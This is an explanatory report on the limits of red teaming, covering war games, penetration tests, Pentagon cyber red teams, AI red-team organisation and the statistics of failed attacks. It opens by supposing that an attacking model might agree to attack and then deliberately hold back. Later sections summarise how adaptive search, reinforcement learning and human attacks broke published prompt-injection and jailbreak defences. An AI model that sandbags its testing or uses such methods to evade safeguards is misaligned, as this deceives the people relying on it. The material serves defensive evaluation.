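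Although 4% is a small share, the refusals probably fall on the most blatantly harmful requests, which may be the ones a developer most needs to test. Refusals are easy to count, but a model that agrees to attack and then holds back is much harder to detect, because the result looks like an ordinary failed attack and makes the target seem secure. A developer can check for this by first running the attacking model against a system with a known weakness of the kind being tested for. If the model fails to exploit that weakness, its failure against the real target is poor evidence that the target is safe.

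## Rules, scope and sponsors that hold a red team back

A red team that knows how thieves work and is willing to copy them can still produce a report that understates what thieves could do, because the sponsor decides how long the test lasts, what it covers and what happens if the red team wins. In the best-documented example, an American war game, the red team sank most of a fleet within minutes, and the organisers put the sunken ships back in play.

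### Millennium Challenge 2002

US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran the Millennium Challenge exercise from 24 July to 15 August 2002 on Congress's orders. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning in weeks the kind of conflict that used to take months. According to the official final report, which the Hoover Institution publishes online, the exercise involved more than 13,500 people at 25 locations and combined real and computer-simulated troops in the same war.

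Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, puts the game's cost at $250 million. The American side, blue, had 350 people and the red team had 90. The game was set in 2007, and red could use only weapons an adversary might have by then, but blue could use some that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well after 2007, such as an airborne laser.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, led the red team. He had played the enemy in the previous year's game, in which the umpires announced that blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the blue commander never knew where they were. When he complained, the command promised him an honest game in 2002. Just before that game began, General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, called it "free play" and said red could win.

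Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended by demanding surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. His forces fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives made suicide attacks. In five or ten minutes they sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships, which carry troops for a landing.

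Van Riper described what happened next in a secret report dated 12 August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*. The Pentagon released part of it after a request that took eleven years, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified documents. Missiles seem to have done most of the damage. Van Riper wrote that his small boats had minimal effects, though they became famous.

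A retired naval officer assessed the losses from the simulation's results. The control group, which ran the game, then ruled that red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the group had worked backwards from the smallest fleet that blue needed to continue.

The control group also restricted what red could do next. It told the red team to place its air defences in the open, where blue could easily destroy them, and forbade it to fire on the aircraft bringing in blue's troops. According to messages that Van Riper reproduces, red's missile units were to switch on their radars and absorb blue's strikes, and the controllers would then turn off any units that survived.

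Other limits had more mundane causes. Red could not begin a major attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. because the organisers lacked the staff to run the game around the clock. The rules for those hours changed twice in two days, and by 29 July they allowed blue's ground forces, but not red's, to start a fight at night. Red also asked to have terrorists shoot down an aircraft bringing American forces to the region. The controllers refused because the computer handling the deployment was short of memory and could not stop to recalculate.

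Van Riper planned to use nerve gas if blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused to allow it, saying that the commander Van Riper was playing would not use it, though Van Riper maintained that the character's official description clearly included a willingness to do so. When red asked again three days later, the controllers said instead that blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the game.

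On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. When Van Riper protested, Kernan told him that the real enemy "would never have done what you did". Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser. On 5 August the controllers learned that blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, so they had red's troops surrender on two of them. Blue also failed to find the red commander, so from that day the controllers gave blue his location until its special forces killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

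Officials denied at the time that anyone had rigged the game. But the command conceded in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that it had constrained red until "the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a blue victory.

### When the organisers have a fair defence

Kernan and his director of experiments, Major General Dean Cash, answered the criticism at a press briefing in September 2002, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*. They mainly argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. In an exercise, troops practise what they already know how to do. The command was trying out new ideas and could learn about them only if certain events took place.

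One of those events was a landing by real troops. The armed services were fighting in Afghanistan and could spare the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. In a real war, Kernan said, a commander who found nerve gas on the landing zone would wait for the weather to clear it or land somewhere else. The experiment had no time to wait and no other training area. Kernan regretted using the words "free play".

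Kernan also disputed how much the sinking of the fleet proved. The real ships had to stay in narrow lanes near the American coast because of commercial traffic, and the simulation copied their positions. The simulated fleet therefore sat close to the enemy's shore instead of over the horizon, where the navy would normally have kept it. The organisers had also switched off the ships' automatic defences in the simulation because the software kept attacking civilian aircraft and shipping.

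These serious objections suggest that the opening attack overstated what a real adversary could have done. Van Riper's report contains a partial check on them. The assessor learned that the simulation had wrongly prevented blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, so he removed every hit by those missiles, which reduced blue's losses by one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. But missiles from land and sea would also have been less dangerous to a fleet that was further away and had working defences, and nobody seems to have recalculated the battle under those conditions.

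Restarting the game was also reasonable. The fleet had been sunk on the fourth day, and without a restart thousands of troops would have had nothing to do. Blue learned from the defeat and fended off red's later attacks. Cash said the attack that sank the fleet had exposed a failure in "operational net assessment", a new intelligence method that was supposed to let the staff anticipate the enemy. He had watched both sides and could see the strike coming, but blue's staff could not.

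Restarting a war game does harm when the people in charge forget why they needed to restart it. In *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions*, the U.S. Naval Institute (2002) recalls that Japanese officers lost several aircraft carriers when they rehearsed the Battle of Midway in a 1942 war game. The umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors, and Japan then lost four carriers in the battle itself.

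The organisers' defence therefore depends on what they later claimed. A headquarters that wants to know whether its staff can plan a landing at short notice may reasonably forbid the red team to use poison gas on the landing zone, but it can't then cite the landing as evidence that American forces would get past an enemy with poison gas. The command's record on such claims is mixed. Zenko reports that officials told journalists the game had validated all 11 of its major concepts. But Kernan said at the September briefing that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and that effects-based operations, a central part of the new way of fighting, needed more work.

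The command could have avoided much of the conflict by separating the two purposes. Kernan pointed out that a simulation can easily be stopped, taken back and run again. The organisers could have let red and blue fight the simulated war to its end, recorded the result, and then held the landing as a drill with no claim about who would win. Zenko thinks problems were inevitable, given Congress's demands and the unclear lines of authority. He adds that Van Riper arrived as a well-known sceptic who wanted to show that the new concepts would fail.

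Van Riper's report also shows how to make limits less misleading. For most of the restrictions he listed, he judged how much they would distort the assessment. He considered the effect of biased coverage by the game's fictional news network minor, that of the ban on night attacks significant, and that of losing an independent enemy commander very significant. Readers can then see which conclusions still hold. Any red team could add such a list to its findings in perhaps a day.

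### What the limits of a penetration test remove

Clients of commercial penetration testers rarely decide the outcome of a test in advance, but their contracts usually set a time limit, exclude some systems and forbid harm to outsiders, regardless of what the testers would be willing to do. Each of these limits has a sensible purpose, and each rules out different attacks.

A time limit rules out attacks that depend on waiting. A thief could work for the cleaning firm at the head office for six months before touching a file. An intruder in the company's network could wait on one infected computer until an administrator logged in to it. A tester with four weeks can do neither. The deadline also makes testers hurry, which makes them easier to notice, so the client may conclude that its alarms would catch somebody willing to work quietly for a year.

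The client can partly make up for this by giving the testers a head start. If a patient attacker would probably get an ordinary employee's password eventually, the client can give the testers one on the first day and let them spend the month finding out what they can reach with it. The result will exaggerate what an impatient attacker could do, so the report has to state the assumption.

Excluding a few systems can weaken a test more than their number suggests. Clients tend to exclude equipment that might break under attack, such as an old payroll server that staff are afraid to restart. This equipment is often out of date and easy to break into, so the excluded systems are likely to include some of the weakest targets. An excluded system may also be a route to other systems or data. Suppose a company has 50 servers, and six of the ten routes an intruder could take to its contracts pass through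 the payroll server. Excluding that server, which is only 2% of the total, removes 60% of the routes from the test.

These figures are invented, but the difficulty is common enough to appear in official reviews of weapons testing. The usual workaround is to build a copy of the fragile system for the testers to attack. A copy is safer, though it may lack the forgotten accounts and improvised connections that make the original vulnerable.

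The ban on harming third parties rules out attacks through the cleaning firm, the company that hosts the client's email, a supplier whose software updates install automatically on the client's machines, and an employee's home computer. A company that has outsourced most of its work may therefore be allowed to test only the part an attacker would care about least.

Testers also can't bribe or threaten staff, or lock the client's files and demand a ransom. Sponsors should keep the ban on threats, but they can test what would happen if a threat worked. A volunteer from the accounts department can play an employee who has given in to blackmail, and the testers can see how much that person can steal before anyone notices. Testers who stop just before locking the files can show that an intruder could have locked them, but the client needs a separate drill to learn how long it would take to restore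 them.

### Pentagon red teams and the most capable attackers

The US Defense Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has published unusually frank judgements of the department's cyber red teams. The director's office checks whether weapons and networks would work in combat and reports to Congress every year.

DOT&E compares red teams with "advanced persistent threats", skilled and usually state-backed hackers who stay inside a network for a long time. In fiscal 2018 it carried out more than 50 cyber assessments and found that a gap remained between the red teams and these attackers, ExecutiveGov reported. In fiscal 2021, after 45 assessments, it described the red teams as "stretched thin by high demand" and lacking the people and resources to imitate the most sophisticated attacks routinely, according to Breaking Defense (2022). In *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*,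 its account of 49 assessments the following year, DOT&E blamed "persistent resource and personnel shortfalls" for the same problem.

The shortage continued in fiscal 2023, partly because commanders had begun to ask for more realistic exercises. DOT&E reported that its teams had portrayed more advanced adversaries at selected events, especially those run by the command responsible for the Pacific, but would need more resources as such events became more common.

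A weak red team is most misleading when it fails to break in. An annual report quoted by MeriTalk noted that Pentagon red teams were sometimes finding it harder to break in, but its assessment was that foreign attackers were improving at least as quickly as the defences. From its red teams' results alone, the Pentagon could have concluded that its networks were becoming safer.

A weak red team's successes are easier to interpret than its failures. In fiscal 2023, red teams disrupted critical missions with relatively simple attacks using radio signals, and the best foreign hackers could presumably do the same.

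DOT&E's most recent report, *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), covers the year to September 2025. The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. The limitations it listed included safety restrictions, and networks or parts of systems that were off-limits to cyber testers. Commercial contracts contain the same kinds of limits, but the buyer here is preparing for war.

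In 2025 the office was able to judge whether 12 systems could survive attack, and it rated 6 of them survivable. Over the previous nine years it had rated 40 of 132 survivable, or 30%. The systems that fell short in 2025 did so mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack. The higher pass rate may mean that the newer systems are better, but 12 is a small sample, and easier tests could also have raised the rate. Anyone comparing pass rates from different years needs to know whether the attackers were equally strong.

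DOT&E's statements describe a gap but don't quantify it, and the office has some interest in finding one because it says its red teams need more money. Still, it has reached the same judgement under several directors, and the specific limits it lists are factual claims that a programme's managers could dispute if they were wrong.

In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Pentagon's drive to field weapons faster could outpace DOT&E's ability to find problems before the weapons are fielded (Defense News, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). Shorter schedules would give red teams less time to find flaws and programmes less time to fix them.

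### AI red teams and the people they report to

An AI developer can limit its red team without writing any rules. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or worked closely with testers. Some worked for technology companies or outside testing firms, and others were university researchers or worked on government projects. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

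Testing usually came late. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after the developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. Fixing a serious design flaw at that stage means rebuilding the product and postponing the launch, which gives managers a reason to hope that nobody finds one, even if they would have welcomed the discovery six months earlier.

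Some managers made this hope clear. One red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. Another was on a team that made a weather-forecasting system produce false reports of disasters. Managers at first thought the reports might be useful for publicity on social media. The team also got into the system's controls and paused the sensors that supplied its data, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw that allowed this. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

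A manager's hint to the testers closely resembles what happened in Millennium Challenge, but the command announced that experiment publicly and recorded what it did to the red team. A hint leaves no record, so someone who later reads that the blue team held out for the last three days of a test can't tell whether the defences improved or the testers took the hint.

Red teams also had little standing. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A junior tester who wants a permanent job has a reason not to embarrass the people who may offer one. One interviewee said that testers who worked beside the developers became less inventive, because they knew how the developers had trained the model and looked for faults where that training led them to expect some.

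Ren and colleagues found that red teamers rarely consulted the people who would use the product. When asked whom they were trying to protect, interviewees gave vague and varied answers, such as teenagers, gullible people, or the company's customers. One company did recruit especially aggressive users to join its attacks. Another, which was developing an AI therapist, brought in psychologists, but their knowledge of patients did not necessarily extend to how patients behave with a chatbot. Their standard questionnaires confused or annoyed people when a chatbot asked the questions.

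Regulation narrowed some tests further. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and internet-monitoring firms. The expert wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four testers divided a similar list among themselves and discussed nothing beyond it. Such a test can show that a company is following the rule, but it gives little evidence of what an attacker could do, because an attacker can ask for dangerous instructions that contain none of the listed words.

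An engineer at an online retailer said her company did no more than this because regulators were unlikely to single it out as long as some competitor was worse. It therefore aimed to be the second least compliant company in the industry. She thought that being the safest would mean a worse experience for customers. Under that policy, the red team can stop once it has found enough to keep the company from being the least compliant.

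The study covered only seventeen people, some recruited through one another, so it can't establish how common these practices are. Their managers might also have described the same events differently. Most of the testers were looking for harmful content, and their experience may not apply to teams that test whether a model could help with a cyberattack, or to developers in other countries. But the pressures have little to do with China. Managers at any developer that tests a finished product a week before launch have the same reasons to prefer that the testers find few problems.

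Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development and drawing on research into both malicious and vulnerable users. Earlier testing would make findings easier to act on, so managers would have less reason to resist them. But it would not help a tester whose boss can still stop an attack with a hint. To guard against that, the team needs to report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date and keep a dated record of every attack it was told to abandon.

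## Testing with old attacks and stopping too early

Even with the sponsor's full permission, a red team can stop before an attack works. The tester at the head office, for example, gave up on the locked records room after one night. Every team has to stop eventually, so the sponsor needs to know how much a given number of failed attacks proves.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose each try of an attack has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success. In 500 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, so most teams that stopped there would report that the defence had held. In 10,000 tries, the chance is over 99.99%. Two equally skilled teams could attack the same system in the same way and reach opposite conclusions only because one had more time.

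A sponsor doesn't know the true success rate and has to work backwards from the failures. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, called the rule of three. If all of n independent tries fail, the sponsor can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. The rule comes from finding the rate p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so p is roughly 3/n. After 500 failures, the upper limit is 3/500, or 0.6%.

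If the success rate really is 0.6%, an attacker who makes another 500 tries has a 95% chance (1 − 0.994⁵⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To reduce that chance to 5%, the defence must hold the attacker's success rate to about 0.01% per try. Showing that it does takes about 29,000 failed tries without a success, nearly sixty times as many as the attacker will make.

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. A red team's sponsor should likewise ask how thoroughly the team looked for weaknesses, since 500 weak attacks prove very little about what a skilled attacker could do.

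*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a tester who tries a million has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. But an adversary doesn't choose inputs at random, and may find a failure by searching for one.

### Old attacks and new ones

The rule of three assumes that the tries are independent and each has the same chance of success. A test made up of old attacks breaks the first assumption. If a developer has trained a model to resist one well-known jailbreak, the model will probably resist 500 similar ones too, and those 500 failures may provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones. The upper limit would then be 26% instead of 0.6%, using the full equation because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few tries.

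The second assumption fails when the attacker learns from earlier tries. Suppose an attacker spends 100 tries working out how a filter decides what to block, with no chance of getting through, and then has a 5% chance on each later try. A red team that stops after the first 100 failures will conclude that the success rate is below 3%. But the attacker has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in the next 100 tries.

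An old attack can also stop working while the weakness behind it remains, because a developer can block one attack without blocking its variants. Programmers can often repair ordinary software with a small code change, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues point out.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, measured how much this matters for AI agents, which are models that can act for a user, for example by sending emails. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes tests of an agent that ran on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The updated model resisted known prompt injections much better than its predecessor. When tried once on each test case, the strongest known attack succeeded in 11% of them.

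Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on some of the agent's tasks and tested them on others, to check that they worked on tasks they weren't designed for. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's setting.

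CAISI also tried five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate was 57% with one try and 80% with 25. If every task had had an independent 57% chance of success on each try, 25 tries would almost always have been enough. The rate was only 80% because some tasks were much harder than others, and repeating the same attack on them didn't help much. After 25 failures with the same attack, a team would probably do better to change its approach than to try again.

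### Twelve defences attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest measurement of the gap in AI. For the paper, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Three of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt, for example to mark which text it should trust. Three train the model on examples of attacks, and four are filters, which check text for signs of an attack. The remaining two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON raises an alarm, on the assumption that the instruction came from text the agent had read.

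The researchers used four kinds of adaptive attack that all repeat the same cycle. The attacker proposes an input, scores how close it came to working, and uses the most promising inputs to propose better ones. A gradient attack calculates which changes to the wording would bring the model closer to giving the forbidden answer. In a reinforcement learning attack, a second AI model proposes the inputs and is rewarded during training for those that score well. In a search attack, an AI model rewrites the best earlier attempts, for up to 800 tries. The fourth kind uses human attackers.

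Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they expected to work best against each defence. The table gives the share of test cases in which the best automated attack succeeded. For defences that can protect different models, the figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except MELON's, which are for Meta's Llama 3.3.

| Defence | Type | Attack | Test cases broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Instructions | Search | 99% |
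| Prompt Sandwiching | Instructions | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Instructions | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% |
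| MELON | Secret | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Reinforcement learning | All, by a different measure |

Against the Data Sentinel defence, the researchers got a model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about as high as with no defence. The attack failed almost completely at first. Partway through training, the attacking model found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence. A tester who extrapolated from the early failures would have badly overestimated the defence.

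Testing only with an old attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. A standard prompt injection succeeded in 30% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and in none with PIGuard, so a developer who tried nothing else might have thought the problem solved. The search attack, however, still succeeded in 71% of cases with PIGuard, compared with 100% without it. PIGuard therefore does some good, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

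The results also depended on the model. The standard injection never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model, but in only 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these figures, though they didn't test that.

Most of the successful searches needed far fewer than 800 tries. Across the pairings of a model with a defence, the median number of tries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, counting only the searches that succeeded. A tester who stopped after ten tries would have missed more than half of the successful attacks on every pairing.

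These attackers had advantages that many real ones lack. They had a lot of computing power, the reinforcement learning attacker was given a description of each defence's method, and the search attack had access to each filter's confidence score for detecting an attack. Security researchers usually grant an attacker this much, because designs leak and a defence that works only while it stays secret may fail without warning. A defence that a few days of computing can break would also do little to stop a wealthy attacker. But the results show what a determined and well-equipped attacker could do, and an ordinary criminal would probably succeed less often.

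The researchers also left out defences in which the agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Prompt injections would have failed against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios, because the text arrives too late to change the plan. Such agents can't do tasks where the next step depends on what they read. But without testing them, the study doesn't show that every kind of defence is weak.

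### Hundreds of people against one program

For the human attack, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote text that an agent would come across while working, watched what the agent did, and tried again. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. The researchers report that people beat every challenge.

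The success rates are much lower as a share of attempts. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model, and on one version of Gemini only 0.4% did. At 0.4%, 100 independent attempts would all fail about two times in three, but 1,000 would include at least one success 98% of the time. A small red team could therefore judge the defence strong even though a large crowd would almost certainly break it.

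The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common, each pairing a defence with a model. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). This is weaker evidence that people are better attackers than it seems, because it compares up to several hundred people with a single run of one program. If each run had an independent 69% chance in every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed in about 97% of them. The real figure would be lower because some scenarios are harder than others, but extra runs would probably have narrowed the gap.

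Comparing the search with individuals is fairer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it did. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

The competitors and the search also had different goals. To score, competitors had to make the agent carry out the attacker's task and still finish the user's, so that the user might not notice anything wrong. The search only had to make the agent carry out the attacker's task. The researchers counted human successes by this easier standard too, but the competitors had been aiming for the harder one, which may have lowered their success rate.

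### Why developers stop testing their own defences

The developers of these defences were capable researchers, and some had tested against attack programs as well as fixed lists. Carlini and colleagues suggest that such tests fall short because developers who have spent months building a defence can easily believe it works, especially once the usual attacks have failed. At that point they need to start trying as hard as they can to prove themselves wrong.

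The way developers work can mislead them even if they are honest. A developer who finds a successful attack normally improves the defence and tests it again, stopping when the known attacks no longer work. The final test is almost certain to show an attack success rate near zero, because the developer kept changing the defence until it did. Some of the 12 defences were designed using known attacks, which makes a good result against similar attacks even less informative.

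Researchers who study image classifiers, programs that label pictures, had this problem earlier. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Attack programs usually find the change by following the gradient, which shows which small changes to the picture would most increase the classifier's error.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, sometimes unintentionally, so that attack programs could no longer find the harmful alterations, although these still existed. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing information and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One of the other two defences held up as well as its developers had claimed.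 It trained the classifier on attacks that a program continually generated, so the classifier could not adjust to a fixed list.

Researchers responded by testing more carefully. Almost nobody tested a defence against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then attacked 13 recent defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and found that every one was weaker than its developers had reported. Many developers had reused an attack that somebody else designed for an earlier defence and had not considered what to change, so the attack was not adapted to the new defence.

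Tramèr and colleagues needed no new tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. They studied each defence and attacked the part they guessed mattered most. More computing time alone would not have made the developers' attacks as effective, because an attack program that optimises for the wrong goal can run for ever without succeeding.

A failed attack may also mean that the test is broken. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, a defence that a leading security conference accepted although its developers had reported no adaptive attacks. They had reported that the classifier was more accurate under attack than in normal use, a sign that the test might be broken. Correcting one line of code raised the attack's success rate to 100%. The developers changed the defence three times in response, and each new version had another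 bug that hid its weakness.

Nicholas Carlini worked on the studies of 2018, 2020 and 2025, so part of the gap in these studies reflects the difference in skill between ordinary developers and one of the most experienced specialists in breaking defences. A sponsor can't assume that every attacker is as skilled as he is. But a published defence stays the same while attackers improve, and only one attacker has to find a method and share it.

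### What real attackers do

Criminals may not bother with attacks like these. Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks on AI systems are often less sophisticated than the ones in academic papers. A thief has no reason to try a prompt injection 800 times if an employee will hand over a password. When the adversary is such a thief, a red team that relies on an elaborate adaptive test of the model will overestimate the risk from prompt injection and miss the bigger risk from employees.

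Sinha and colleagues report that hackers already use AI models as tools to help with parts of an attack or to automate them. A common jailbreak test asks a model for something plainly forbidden and counts how often it refuses. A hacker might instead ask for help with several pieces of programming that each look innocent, and never need a jailbreak. Repeating the forbidden requests 10,000 times would not reveal this.

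Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teams don't properly emulate adversaries. Majumdar and colleagues found that most tests are only in English and that most AI experts don't consider the risk from insiders, such as an employee of the company that runs the system. A fluent speaker of another language or a resentful employee could succeed with a technically crude attack.

A developer could measure the mismatch from its own records by checking, for each confirmed case of misuse, whether its testers had tried the same method before the model's release. If they had tried the method used in 12 of 40 cases, the tests covered 30% of the misuse that the developer knew about. The share of all misuse covered could be lower, because a developer is less likely to notice misuse by a method it has never thought of.

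### Forecasts of AI's abilities in biology

A red team also has to judge how much help an attacker could get from AI, which changes quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They asked, among other things, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving problems in virology experiments.

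The median forecast was that AI would not match the team until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had matched it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the team. A red team that relied on the forecast would have left an expert-level assistant out of its threat model for at least five years too long.

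The institute later found an error in the opposite direction. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use AI models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecast among 77 forecasters was that 27% of the novices with AI would finish all three tasks, and 12% of those without it. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

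Those percentages come to about four people with AI and five without, too few to rule out that AI helped somewhat or hindered. Newer models might also help novices more than those of mid-2025 did. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, with a median of 40% for the group with AI, while superforecasters predicted 16%.

The two results are compatible, because answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying one out. Experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, then overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. To find out how much a model helps an attacker, a red team has to watch people as skilled as the attacker attempt a safe version of the task, and repeat the exercise when better models appear.

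## Recruiting offenders and former criminals

A sponsor can hire someone who has been an attacker instead of guessing what one would do. At the head office, that might mean adding a convicted thief to the four testers. Supporters hope the thief will bring better ideas, better judgement and fewer qualms. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by giving burglars the same task as residents, police officers or students.

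### Which houses look vulnerable

In 1989 the psychologists Macdonald and Gifford published a study of 23 men in a Canadian prison, all convicted at least once of breaking into a home. The men rated how vulnerable 50 detached houses were to burglary, based on photographs. Shaw and Gifford (1994), in *Residents and Burglars Assessment of Burglary Risk from Defensible Space Cues*, asked 50 local residents to do the same. The residents' ratings correlated with the burglars' at 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

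With a correlation of 0.68, residents and burglars can still disagree a lot about particular houses. If the ratings follow a bell curve, only five or six of the ten houses that residents think most vulnerable will also be among the burglars' top ten, compared with about two if the ten were picked at random. The correlation also doesn't measure whether one group's ratings are higher overall, so it could be just as high if residents thought every house was safer than burglars did.

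The two groups had different reasons for their ratings. *Burglars' Assessments of Territoriality and Burglary Risk from Defensible Space Cues* (Shaw, 1996) describes a further analysis of the burglars' answers, in which only two features mattered when all of them were analyzed together. The burglars thought a house was safer if people could see it easily from the road, and more at risk if it was worth more. Residents also paid attention to visibility, but their ratings were unrelated to the house's value. They seem to have considered how easy a house would be to enter, but given little thought to a burglar's motive for choosing it.

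Police work doesn't seem to teach officers to judge houses as burglars do. In *Defensible space theory and the police* (Ham-Rowbottom, Gifford and Shaw, 1999), 41 police officers rated 50 photographs of houses. The officers did consider a house's value, but overall their ratings were very similar to the residents' and less similar to the burglars'. A sponsor who hires a former police officer to think like a burglar may therefore get a judgment closer to a resident's.

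These comparisons don't show that the burglars were right, because the researchers compared opinions with other opinions, not with records of which houses thieves had entered. Burglars generally say that expensive houses are more at risk, but Shaw cites research in which both richer and poorer households reported the highest burglary rates, possibly because many burglars live in poorer areas and choose the most valuable house nearby. Burglars also disagree with one another. In several interview studies they said that fences and hedges attracted them by hiding them from view, but the 23 men's ratings were unrelated to fences and other barriers. One burglar's opinion is therefore good evidence of what he would do, but weaker evidence of what other burglars would do.

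### Burglars in virtual houses

In *Learning on the job*, Nee, van Gelder and colleagues (2019) had people carry out a whole burglary on a laptop, in a virtual street of five terraced houses. The final sample had 56 experienced burglars and 50 other offenders, all recruited in British prisons, and 55 people without a criminal background, recruited from job centres and community centres in similar areas. Participants could walk around for as long as they liked, choose a house, enter at the front or back, and take any of up to 159 objects. The researchers told them to treat it as a real burglary and to remember that somebody might disturb them.

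| Average or share of group | Burglars | Other offenders | Non-offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance walked before entering | 115 m | 95 m | 80 m |
| Chose a house at the end of the row | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Entered at the back | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| Time inside | 8 min 18 s | 8 min 31 s | 6 min 43 s |
| Objects taken | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Value of objects | €2,571 | €2,597 | €2,927 |

The burglars covered more ground than the non-offenders before going in, but did not take significantly longer. Their preference for end houses, which are easier to get in and out of, is the clearest difference in the study. The result for back doors is less certain. Nee and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but the standard test on these counts gives about a 7% probability of differences that large by chance, above the usual 5% threshold.

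Once inside, the burglars were no faster and their haul was worth no more. The non-offenders finished fastest because they hurried from room to room picking up televisions and computers. The game made this easier than in a real burglary, since players could leave any number of objects in the hallway and count them as stolen. The burglars' haul weighed 27% less than the non-offenders' and took up 27% less space, which would matter to someone leaving on foot.

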